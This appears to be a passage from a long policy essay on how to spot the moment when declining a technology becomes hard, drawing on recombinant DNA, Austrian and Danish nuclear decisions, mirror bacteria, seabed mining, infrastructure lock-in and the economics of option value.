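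Boyer described the experiment at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two younger researchers asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them, and the Academy turned to Berg.

The result was a public letter with eleven signatures, including Cohen's and Boyer's. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They asked for the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards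 better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and for an international meeting early the next year.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", a letter published in July 1974, warned that several groups were about to use the technique on DNA from viruses, animals and other bacteria, and that altered *E. coli* might pass the new genes on to bacteria in people, animals and plants. It called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It did not argue that stopping would be harder in a year or two. The signers were responding to a possible harm, and their signal to act was that the experiments had become technically easy.

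They still acted early, because the harm they feared could come from the first experiment of the wrong kind. Preventing it meant acting before there was a product, a factory or a customer. With leaded petrol, the feared harm to the public would take years of sales, so waiting for evidence of it meant waiting until motorists depended on the fuel.

### Who had to agree, and who had money in it

Scientists everywhere observed the halt, although many protested. It helped that only a small group of laboratories had the techniques and that their leaders met several times a year. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also paid for most of the work and could withdraw the money. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already started.

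Some Europeans suspected that the proposed moratorium was a trick. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were running a closed shop. On this view, the Americans had obtained some interesting first results and would probably keep exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out. There is no sign that they cheated, but when a leader offers to stop, those who are behind are bound to suspect this.

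The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in the last week of February 1975. About 150 scientists came, some 60 of them from outside the United States. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now called for the halt to end without elaborate restrictions, and Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked what had changed in six months. Very little had been learned since July. The most useful new idea was to work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, proposed that work should resume with safeguards, and the participants voted in favour by a show of hands. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen.

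In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments by risk and assigned each class a level of containment. They wanted protection to start strict and change as people learned more. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

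One warning at Asilomar did concern a closing chance, but it was the scientists' chance to write the rules themselves, not the public's chance to refuse the technology. It came from a panel of lawyers who spoke on the third evening. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled the message for Michigan Public (2025): if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful, others who knew less and had less sympathy for the research would step in. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975, thought the lawyers' talk of lawsuits and labour inspectors made the scientists more determined to finish with an agreement. A group of dissenting biologists asked for public participation before any restart, but their request got no formal discussion.

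The public's chance was narrowing, and a few people at Asilomar had evidence of it. Yi's account gives the dates. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin, and an official in Stanford's patent office read the story. Cohen signed an invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before the letter appeared. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the halt. Berg learned of the application before the conference and, according to the historian Matthew Cobb, worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants did not know about the application.

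In April 1976 Boyer and an investor founded Genentech to make drugs from engineered bacteria. The NIH guidelines came out that July but applied only to laboratories that took federal money. In under two years, the technology had gone from having no owners to having a patent application and a company that the NIH could not regulate. A patent filing is a good sign that somebody expects to lose money if work on a technology stops, but the scientists deciding whether to stop treated this one as an embarrassment.

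### What the DNA restrictions cost

The NIH guidelines graded laboratories from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers on the way out). For some experiments they also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not relax the guidelines substantially until the end of 1978.

The outcome supports critics of the restrictions. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, accepted that the people who had seen no risk at all were right. By then, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work was unregulated. The rules might explain the safety record while they were in force, but the record after they were lifted is much stronger evidence that they had been stricter than necessary.

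Fredrickson objects to using any of this against the people at Asilomar, who could not have known it, and Fischhoff's experiments are a reason to take the objection seriously. But part of the complaint does not depend on hindsight, because nobody hurried to test whether the restrictions were still needed. Two British bacteriologists presented evidence at the conference that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Scientists did not set aside the fear of turning that strain into an epidemic germ until a meeting in 1977, and the rules stayed strict for more than a year after that.

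The race to make human insulin gives some idea of the burden the rules imposed. Cloning the human gene required a P4 laboratory, and hardly any existed. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, and eventually destroyed the clones. Harvard's Walter Gilbert and his collaborators ended up in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Boyer's company avoided the problem by building an artificial gene out of chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and had bacteria making insulin by September 1978. So the rules probably had more effect on who won than on when diabetics got the drug. Research on tumour viruses had no such way around the rules, and Watson later regretted having signed the letter. Europe's new molecular biology laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that soon became obsolete when the rules were relaxed.

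But the halt itself lasted seven months and covered two kinds of experiment. It was a small burden because the signatories had fixed a meeting at which they would have to defend continuing it. The four years of rules that followed were a greater burden, since they could be amended but set no date by which anyone had to do so. Berg and Singer argue that the caution also helped, since Congress never passed a restrictive law. That may be true, but public hearings and local fights over laboratories followed anyway, and the letter itself had drawn attention to the danger.

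### A finished reactor and an unbuilt one

Austria refused nuclear power at about the last possible moment. Construction of a reactor of roughly 700 megawatts began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, and by 1978 it was complete, with the fuel on site. The national electricity company and several provincial ones owned it, and the unions and most of industry wanted it running. The conservative opposition would not share responsibility for starting it without a settled plan for the waste, so the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, held a referendum on 5 November 1978, which he expected to win.

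The no side won with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of around 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote no. He stayed in office and won the next election comfortably. Parliament banned nuclear power stations in the December after the referendum. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985 in case the decision was reversed, and are usually estimated to have spent about 14 billion schillings in total, or roughly €1 billion.

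That figure overstates what the voters gave up, because the construction money had already been spent. By refusing in November 1978, they gave up the value of about 5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, minus the expense of producing it. The utilities later built a coal-fired station nearby at Dürnrohr.

The voters also stopped Zwentendorf before its reactor started. Building the plant had already made it harder to abandon, and the first chain reaction would have made it harder still. Because the reactor had never run, it was not radioactive, so the owners could sell parts to German plants of similar design and let engineers train inside the building. Dismantling a used reactor takes decades and requires somewhere to put the remains. Kreisky had called the referendum to get out of a political deadlock, and the planned start-up set the deadline. There is little to suggest that many voters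 were thinking about the cost of dismantling.

Denmark rejected nuclear power before it started building a nuclear power plant. Its utilities wanted reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and had looked for sites, and the country had a respected nuclear research centre at Risø. In 1976 the government put off the decision, partly because of the waste. On 29 March 1985 an opposition majority in parliament told the government to plan the country's energy without nuclear power. The conservative-led cabinet disagreed but gave way.

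By the time Denmark refused nuclear power in 1985, its utilities had converted their oil-fired stations to coal, North Sea gas was arriving, and demand had grown more slowly than forecast. No one had ordered a reactor, so there was none to write off. The Danes were not rushing to decide before a first order, which would have been the obvious marker. They had postponed the choice for nine years, during which it became easier to refuse because the alternatives improved. The refusal has also stayed fairly easy to undo. In May 2025 the Danish government announced that it would study newer types of reactor, which commits it to nothing. Austria, by contrast, put its ban into the constitution in 1999.

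### The critics' case on nuclear power

Coal was the main alternative to nuclear power in both countries. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson compares the deaths caused by each. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people quickly and is usually projected to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 23,600 people in 2004 alone, and 13,200 in 2010 after tighter controls. Parson points out that the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet reactors run by Soviet operators, had as many as three accidents like Chernobyl a year, and still saved thousands of lives.

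A rough calculation brings this down to the size of Zwentendorf. American coal plants produced about 1,980 terawatt-hours in 2004 and 1,850 in 2010, so Parson's figures work out at

23,600 / 1,980 ≈ 12 and 13,200 / 1,850 ≈ 7 deaths per terawatt-hour.

If coal had replaced all of Zwentendorf's 5 terawatt-hours a year, it would have caused 35 to 60 deaths a year, or between 1,000 and 1,800 over thirty years. The true number is probably lower, because Austria has a lot of hydropower and the coal plant at Dürnrohr had good filters. Neither figure includes the effects of warming from the carbon dioxide. Denmark had more to lose than Austria, because it made about nine-tenths of its electricity from coal in the mid-1980s.

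The people who refused could not have looked these numbers up, because good estimates of deaths from fine particles date mostly from the 1990s. Collingridge's complaint that harm becomes apparent too late applies to the substitute as well as to the technology under debate, but in 1978 almost all the argument was about the technology. An institution that declines something should at least ask what people will use instead.

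The critics' case has gaps. Parson concedes that a few decades without many deaths cannot settle how likely a rare catastrophe is, and that countries such as the United States still lack a sound way to dispose of the most dangerous waste or to be sure that nobody diverts material into weapons. The comparison also leaves out construction costs. Many reactors that American utilities began in the 1970s cost several times the original estimate, and a Danish programme starting in 1985 could easily have overrun in the same way. But the critics are right by a wide margin on deaths alone, and on that measure Austria's refusal looks like a mistake, even though it was well timed.

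### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA has right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror infection, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. A mirror bacterium that could live on simple nutrients might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

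The group thought a mirror organism was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Some of its members had hoped to build one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell but gave it up.

This warning came much further ahead of the experiment than the Berg letter did, and it said more about how the obstacles would be overcome. Chemists are learning to make larger mirror molecules, and other laboratories are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once both succeed, it would take much less work to combine them. The warning therefore called for ruling out research aimed at mirror bacteria while such bacteria were still out of reach, and asked funders to declare that they would not pay for it. It did not object to mirror molecules as such, which are promising as drugs because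 the body breaks them down slowly.

Very little money depends on mirror organisms, so refusing them is about as cheap as a refusal can be. Firms that make mirror drugs do have some interest in the tools, and the argument about a marker now centers on one of them, the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror version would let companies make mirror proteins in bulk, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China made a mirror enzyme that could produce the long RNA strands a ribosome needs, though a working mirror ribosome is still a long way off. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before the mirror ribosome or after it. Stopping before it would give up a useful product for a margin of safety, because once the ribosome existed, anyone who wanted to make a mirror cell would have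 much less left to do.

Scientific bodies moved fairly quickly. Researchers discussed mirror life at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and philanthropic foundations paid for much of the discussion through a new Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. None of this is binding on laboratories. In 1974 one American agency paid for most of the relevant work, but the skills for mirror biology are spread over several countries and many funders, and a single determined group with enough money could break the agreement.

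If the warning is wrong, the loss will be small for some time, because few people wanted mirror bacteria for anything that mirror molecules couldn't do. The loss would grow if nervous funders stopped supporting work on the molecules too. The signatories of 1974 also meant to restrict only a few experiments, but they ended up with rules for the whole field.

### Deep-sea mining

Potato-sized lumps called nodules cover parts of the Pacific floor. They contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the law of the sea, the International Seabed Authority, a body of about 170 members, decides who may mine them beyond national waters. It has issued around thirty exploration contracts but has not yet agreed on rules for mining.

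A 1994 agreement contains a clause meant to stop members from delaying the rules indefinitely. If a state says that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining licence, the Authority's 36-member Council has two years to finish the rules. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider the application and may approve it provisionally. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used the clause in the summer of 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023. It acted on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that was about to list its shares in New York.

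This was a very clear marker, because both the date and the mechanism were public. The voting rules made it more alarming, because once the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its interest groups. If all 36 members vote, refusal takes at least 24 votes.

The threat did lead opponents to organize. Only a handful of states were calling for a pause or a ban in mid-2022, but by the summer of 2025 nearly forty were, including France, Germany and Britain. Several large buyers, among them BMW and Google, had promised in 2021 not to use the metals for the time being. But by 9 July 2023, the Council had not finished the rules and the company had not applied. The members set a new target of 2025, which they also missed. Everyone had known the date for two years, yet it was about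 as hard to refuse after it as before.

The change came from outside the treaty. The United States never joined it and has its own seabed mining law, passed in 1980. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under that law, and five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, finished a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining together. The Authority's head called the American route a breach of international law. Still, the company now needed approval from only one government, which wanted it to succeed, and no longer needed the 24 votes. People had spent four years watching the treaty deadline, which was real but did not apply to this decision.

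Norway's pause on seabed mining shows that a refusal may have little to do with how much time is left to refuse. Its parliament opened part of the country's own seabed to mining in January 2024. That December, a small left-wing party whose votes the government needed made its support for the budget depend on holding back the first licences.

Supporters of mining argue that refusing also does harm. Much of the world's new nickel comes from Indonesia, where companies clear rainforest to reach it, and a ban on seabed mining would probably lead to more clearing. This argument is fair but weaker than it was in 2021, because many carmakers have since moved to batteries without nickel or cobalt. A mistaken refusal is also easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. British researchers revisited a strip of seabed that a test machine had crossed in 1979 and reported in 2025 that the tracks were still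 visible after 44 years. Some animals had returned, but others were still scarce. A government that wrongly refuses to mine can change its mind later, because the nodules have lain on the seabed for millions of years and will remain there.

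## Which signals came early enough to be used?

The treaty deadline for seabed mining was public and precise, but it turned out to matter little. A signal is useful only if it comes while there is still time to refuse and concerns something that makes refusing harder. Some signals are available before anyone has bought a technology, because they depend only on its design.

### What a design can show

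Collingridge looked for four indicators that a technology would be inflexible: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling recount that he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. The owners of such a technology are slow to correct mistakes, and the corrections are expensive.

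Checking the plans for all four indicators would have given timely warning about Zwentendorf and Concorde, but little warning about leaded petrol, which came from small plants and worked in existing cars. The indicators do not cover complementary assets, such as the cars built later that needed leaded petrol.

The American supersonic airliner had most of Collingridge's features, yet Congress could still stop it in 1971. So the four indicators give a fair idea of how expensive a technology would be to remove once in use, but not of whether or when it will come into use.

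Large, slow projects are at least easy to watch. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dispute among physicists over whether collisions in two new particle accelerators, at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Nobody thought an explicit moratorium necessary, because only those two machines could do the experiments and both were still under construction. Leaded petrol had no comparable switch-on date to watch for.

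### What the cases add

The historical cases suggest further signals, such as contracts, scheduled tests, purchases of complementary assets, lobbying and the loss of rival suppliers. The lead times below run from the signal to when the chance to decline closed, and most are approximate.

| Signal | Case | Years of warning | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract due for signature | BT and Huawei, 2003 | 2 | No. Officials did not tell ministers |
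| Treaty with no way out | Concorde, 1962 | Under 1 | No. Ministers signed it |
| Purchase of complementary assets | Leaded petrol, 1925 | Up to 10 | No |
| Organised lobbying | Leaded petrol, 1925 | Up to 10 | No. The company was left free to resume sales |
| Machines built around one gas | CFCs, 1930 | No clear date | No. Nobody knew of the harm |
| Scheduled test | Hydrogen bomb, 1951 | 1 | Advisers asked for a delay and failed |
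| Scheduled deployment | Multiple-warhead missiles, 1969 | 1 | The Senate passed a nonbinding resolution |
| Planned start-up | Zwentendorf, 1972 | 6 | Yes, mostly for other reasons |
| Patent application | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 1 to 2 | No |
| Remaining technical obstacles | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 10 or more, by estimate | Partly. Nothing is binding |
| Fewer alternatives on sale | Steam cars, 1904 | None: at least 6 years late | No |
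| Rivals expected to take the market | American supersonic airliner, 1962 | False alarm | Yes. The government started the project |
| Test expected to start an arms race | Anti-satellite missile, 1985 | False alarm | Yes. Congress stopped the tests |
| Treaty deadline | Seabed mining, 2021 | False alarm | Yes. Opponents organised |

Contracts and tests usually gave only a year or two of warning. Complementary assets gave more, but unlike contracts and tests, they didn't come with a date.

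In several cases more warning would have made little difference, because the people with authority either did not hear of the problem, as with BT's contract, or wanted to go ahead, as with Concorde. Of the refusals in the table, the one on mirror bacteria is the clearest example of people refusing partly because they expected it to become harder to refuse later. It is too early to know whether that refusal will hold.

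The false alarms all depended on other people's choices, whether those of foreign manufacturers and airlines, the Soviet government, or a mining company and the states that had to judge its application. Congress's decision to stop the anti-satellite tests may also have helped prevent the arms race that opponents had predicted. The three false alarms in this table can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are wrong.

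Energetic lobbying was an unreliable sign that the chance to decline a technology was closing. The seller of leaded petrol defended it in 1925 and won, but the supporters of the supersonic airliner and of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant were also organised, and they lost.

### Signals that come too late

In the cases of steam cars and Huawei's broadband rivals, the number of alternatives on sale fell too late to serve as a warning. By the time suppliers are scarce, the cheap chance to decline a technology has usually passed.

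Sales figures have a similar weakness. A 1990 study by the management scholars Anderson and Tushman covered cement and glass from the late nineteenth century to 1980, and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. In every industry they studied, sales peaked only after a standard design had emerged. A single standard generally emerged after a technical breakthrough, unless patents were an important factor. The breakthrough design itself never became the standard, and the standard lagged behind the best technology of its day.

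An observer can therefore expect a standard to appear, but will have trouble identifying it except in retrospect. The standard is unlikely to be the most advanced design. A peak in sales comes too late to be a useful signal, and nobody can recognise it until sales have fallen. A design with most of this year's sales might also lose them next year. However, Anderson and Tushman found that the length of the unsettled period depends on how the breakthrough affects firms' existing skills, so an observer might be able to guess roughly how long the choice will stay open.

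The signs are much easier to read once a large system is mature. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, draw on the historian Thomas Hughes, who described how businesses, government agencies, professional societies and educational institutions form around machines. A technology with its own regulator and degree courses is no longer easy to decline. But the paper adds later phases in which people challenge such systems and some go into decline, as electric streetcars did in the United States and coal did in Britain.

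As a rough rule, orders and plans show that a chance to decline a technology is closing. Market share and installed equipment record what people have already done, so they show this only after the chance has closed. In 1925, they did not reflect the carmakers' plans.

### Commitments made before the decision

Politicians may commit themselves to a project long before the parliamentary vote that appears to be the last chance to refuse it. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, examined two Dutch railways. The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 kilometres from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany. HSL-South is the Dutch part of the high-speed line to Brussels and Paris. The formal decision to build both came in 1996, but Cantarelli and colleagues place the real decision in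 1992, when the government began a special planning procedure for each.

The study used four signs of commitment: time or money already spent, a need to justify earlier choices, growing commitment despite bad news, and the loss of alternatives. The freight line entered the government's transport plan in 1990, before anyone had properly studied alternatives such as carrying more goods by barge. For the high-speed line, ministers from four countries agreed on a network in 1986, and a required speed of 300 kilometres an hour then ruled out most use of existing track. An outsider could have noticed much of this years before the vote.

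Cantarelli and colleagues give the final costs and the overruns measured from each date, from which it is possible to work out the estimates.

| | 1992 estimate | 1996 estimate | Final cost | Overrun from 1992 | Overrun from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €2.83 billion | €4.14 billion | €4.66 billion | 65% | 13% |
| HSL-South | €1.42 billion | €3.41 billion | €7.17 billion | 404% | 110% |

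The estimated cost of the high-speed line had more than doubled by 1996, and the politicians approved it anyway. Inflation or design changes may explain some of the increase, but when an estimate doubles and nobody changes their mind, they have probably already made the decision.

Some of this was deliberate. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the procedure for the freight line made the project harder to reverse, "which was exactly as the Cabinet had intended". Parliament might need a warning that a choice is closing, but ministers who are closing it on purpose, as the British did with Concorde, do not.

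There are two reasons to be cautious about the 1992 date. Cantarelli and colleagues chose it knowing that both projects had been built and had overrun, and they did not look for projects that showed the same early signs but that politicians then dropped. They also accept that the government could still have withdrawn before construction started. Politicians probably lost their willingness to stop in 1992, and a new government or a worse scandal might have revived it.

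Private companies seem to behave similarly. According to JPT, a trade journal for petroleum engineers, firms commit to most industrial projects once they have settled the scope, before the main engineering design. They reverse course at the official investment decision only if something fundamental has changed, so a regulator who waits for the official announcement will usually act after the firm has committed. Firms that bid for work, such as some wind developers, may have to commit even earlier.

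### What it would cost to get out

An analyst can estimate directly how hard a technology will be to abandon, instead of looking for the moment of commitment. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson 2015) did this for equipment that emits carbon dioxide. Three of its four measures are how long the equipment lasts, how much more carbon dioxide new equipment will emit over its lifetime than a low-carbon plan would allow, and a ratio of market shares, which is a proxy for the influence of habits, lobbies and institutions. Coal, for example, was projected to supply 44% of the world's electricity in 2030 on a high-carbon path and 23% on a low-carbon one, a ratio of about 1.9.

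The remaining measure is the carbon price at which an owner would scrap working equipment and replace it. If the replacement emits nothing,

carbon price = (full cost of the new equipment − running cost of the old) / emissions of the old,

with everything measured per unit of output. Suppose a coal station costs $30 to run for each megawatt-hour and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while new wind power costs $57. The owner will switch when the carbon price reaches (57 − 30)/0.9 = $30 a tonne.

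That is about what Erickson found for coal stations, which last 45 years on average. For gas stations the price was about $20. For petrol and diesel cars it was over $1,000, because the fuel and emissions a driver saves are small compared with the price of a new car. Collingridge's indicators would not have predicted this, since a car is small, quick to build and shorter-lived than a power station. Buying an efficient car in the first place would have cost far less than replacing an inefficient one later, and the gap between those costs directly measures how much the chance to decline has closed.

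An analyst can make this calculation before anyone builds anything. The numerator does not depend on the harm, so it would work equally well for a technology whose dangers were still unknown, giving the compensation each owner would need to give up the equipment.

The answers depend on the accuracy of forecasts. Erickson used scenarios from the International Energy Agency and had to assume how quickly wind power and other substitutes would get cheaper over half the lifetime of the equipment. Solar panels and batteries have since become cheaper faster than most forecasters expected, so some of the exit costs calculated in 2015 were probably too high. The market-share ratio is also crude, and Erickson suggests a closer study could count campaign contributions, research spending and jobs.

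### Slower recovery from shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists sometimes try to detect an approaching tipping point without modelling its causes. They look for slower recovery from disturbances, which tends to occur as a system becomes less stable.

In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) looked for such signals in Britain's second-hand car market. They used daily data from the website Auto Trader, from 2018 to July 2023, to calculate the share of advert views that went to electric cars. They called their results "opportunity" signals because they wanted electric cars to succeed. Someone who hoped to keep a new technology out would treat the same results as a warning that the chance to decline it was closing.

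The share jumped five times: after two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, during a fuel shortage in September 2021, and when fuel prices rose in March and June 2022. Boulton and colleagues counted the days the share took to fall three-quarters of the way back after each jump. It took more than six times as long after the June 2022 jump as after the one in November 2020.

They also measured how closely each day resembled the day before, using the equation

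tomorrow's deviation = *α* × today's deviation + random noise,

where the deviation is the distance from the trend. If *α* is 0.5, a jump loses three-quarters of its size in two days. If *α* is 0.9, this takes about 13 days. The swings also get bigger, because old shocks are still fading when new ones arrive. With the same noise, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *α*²), so it is almost four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. When *α* reaches 1, the share no longer tends to return at all.

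Both *α* and the variance rose over the whole period. For cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000, Boulton and colleagues thought the market might have tipped around December 2022, and *α* had been rising most clearly since the middle of 2021. If they are right, the signal came about 18 months before the chance to decline closed, but they found it afterwards, using later data.

The journal published the referees' objections along with the replies from Boulton and colleagues. Lennart Baumgärtner pointed out that each measurement covered a two-year window, so a single spike could affect the results for two years. He also doubted the significance test, which compared the real trend with trends in randomly shuffled data. Shuffling removes the ordinary resemblance between one day and the next, so it may make a chance trend look more impressive than it is. Boulton and colleagues replied that shuffling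 was meant to remove this resemblance and, more convincingly, that the pattern survived with shorter windows.

The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from so few episodes, and the authors softened their claims. The slow recoveries also have a simpler explanation. A government announcement is over in a day, but fuel stayed expensive for weeks, so interest in electric cars would have lasted longer in 2022 even if the market had been as stable as before. Measuring recovery in relative terms adjusts for the size of a shock but not for how long it lasts.

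Nobody knows how often this method gives false alarms, because it hasn't been tested on many markets that never tipped. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can rise for other reasons, that most of the trends within separate price bands were not statistically significant, and that a sudden ban could tip a market with no warning. It is also not yet clear whether this signal was right. Electric cars' share of new sales seems to have levelled off in 2023, then rose above 18% in 2024. *Turning short term demand into a sustainable used market*, by the vehicle rental and leasing trade body BVRLA, reports record growth in second-hand sales, but sales can grow quickly without electric cars coming to dominate the market.

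A plainer signal had been available since 2020, when sales of new electric cars rose abruptly. Many of those cars were on three-year leases. They started coming back for resale in March 2023, and second-hand prices fell. Both were predictable from the sales figures and the length of the leases.

### Why some risks are easier to catch

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson asks why institutions have managed some technological risks much better than others. He looks separately at whether people knew enough and whether they had the power to act.

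Institutions have done fairly well when a technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A factory may use a new process but release a pollutant that chemists already understand. Regulators often lose the first fights over such a pollutant and win later, as the problem grows and filters improve. Acting late works if they can clean up the technology without abandoning it and the damage in the meantime is not permanent. Leaded petrol fits this pattern badly, since institutions handled it poorly even though doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Collingridge called part of the trouble the "Kehoe problem", after Robert Kehoe. Genus and Stirling describe it as a few experts controlling a whole area of research, which can make even a familiar danger look uncertain.

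Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes. Parson counts them as successes because operators built in backup systems and strict routines without waiting to understand every possible failure. The operators were few enough to supervise, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Such precautions make a technology safer but no easier to abandon.

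Risks from research have been the easiest to stop in time. The examples are recombinant DNA, the particle accelerators, and experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. All three involved a small circle of researchers and powerful public funders, which helped in the case of recombinant DNA. Somebody also had to plan and pay for each experiment beforehand, so there was usually something to watch. Parson admits that the good outcomes may owe as much to luck as to good judgement.

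Institutions have struggled most when scientists discovered that something already in wide use caused harm in a previously unknown way, as with CFCs and the ozone layer or car exhaust and smog. They have also struggled when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as with the effect of smartphones on teenagers. The difficulty of giving up the technology then also depends on people's habits, which contracts don't record.

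Parson's last group is technologies without clear boundaries, including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Each name covers many different activities, so a law may restrict too much or too little, and researchers can get round it with small changes, as they did with attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. This variety also makes it harder to choose signals that the chance to decline is closing. Observers had a single reactor to watch at Zwentendorf and a single test for the hydrogen bomb. For these broader technologies, people would first have to agree on which purchases or experiments mattered, then keep revising the list as developers found other routes.

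## When should an institution act on a signal instead of waiting to learn more?

An institution that sees a signal that a technology will soon be hard to give up still has to decide whether to refuse it, adopt it or, in many cases, wait for more evidence. Refusing may mean losing something useful to avoid a harm that would never have appeared, while adopting may make it very difficult to withdraw later. Economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile.

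### The value of waiting

*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wilderness that developers could build on now or later but could never restore. Planners who compare only average costs and benefits will build too readily, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved much the same thing with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The result holds even for people who don't mind risk. But Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that planners should still build at once if building is worth enough, even though they cannot undo it.

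A small example shows how this works. Suppose a technology is worth 10 to its users in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case the second period is worth −100 to anyone still using it. Users who learn this after the first period can avoid the loss by withdrawing at an exit cost of *K*, which is less than 100. An institution that adopts at once can expect

10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × *K*) = 18 − 0.2*K*.

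Now suppose the institution will learn after the first period whether the technology is safe, even if nobody uses it, perhaps because a laboratory is testing it. An institution that waits gets nothing in the first period and adopts in the second only if the technology is safe, so it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. Adopting at once is better than waiting only if 18 − 0.2*K* is more than 8, or *K* is below 50.

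If *K* is 70, adopting at once is worth 4. An institution that compared this only with refusing permanently would adopt, but waiting is worth 8.

The example also shows when a signal that the chance to decline is closing should change a decision. If new factories are about to raise the exit cost from 30 to 70, an institution that was going to adopt should wait instead. If they are about to raise the exit cost from 10 to 40, the institution should still adopt, even though the cost will quadruple.

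### When refusing is also hard to undo

Refusing a technology can also impose costs that can't be recovered. A ban may force firms to scrap working machines or build substitutes. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs two kinds of irreversibility. Lasting harm is a reason to restrict something early, while unrecoverable policy costs are a reason to wait until people know more about the harm.

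Pindyck's example is a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant at a cost of $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment. In ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation puts the policy's benefits at $2.5 billion, which favors adopting it now. The government could instead wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the figure is $30. The table compares the savings from waiting with the extra damage from the delay, in billions of dollars.

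| Situation | Policy cost saved by waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.33 | 1.24 | Wait |
| The pollutant fades half as fast | 1.33 | 1.49 | Act now |
| The government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.73 | 0.82 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.33 | 0.82 | Wait |

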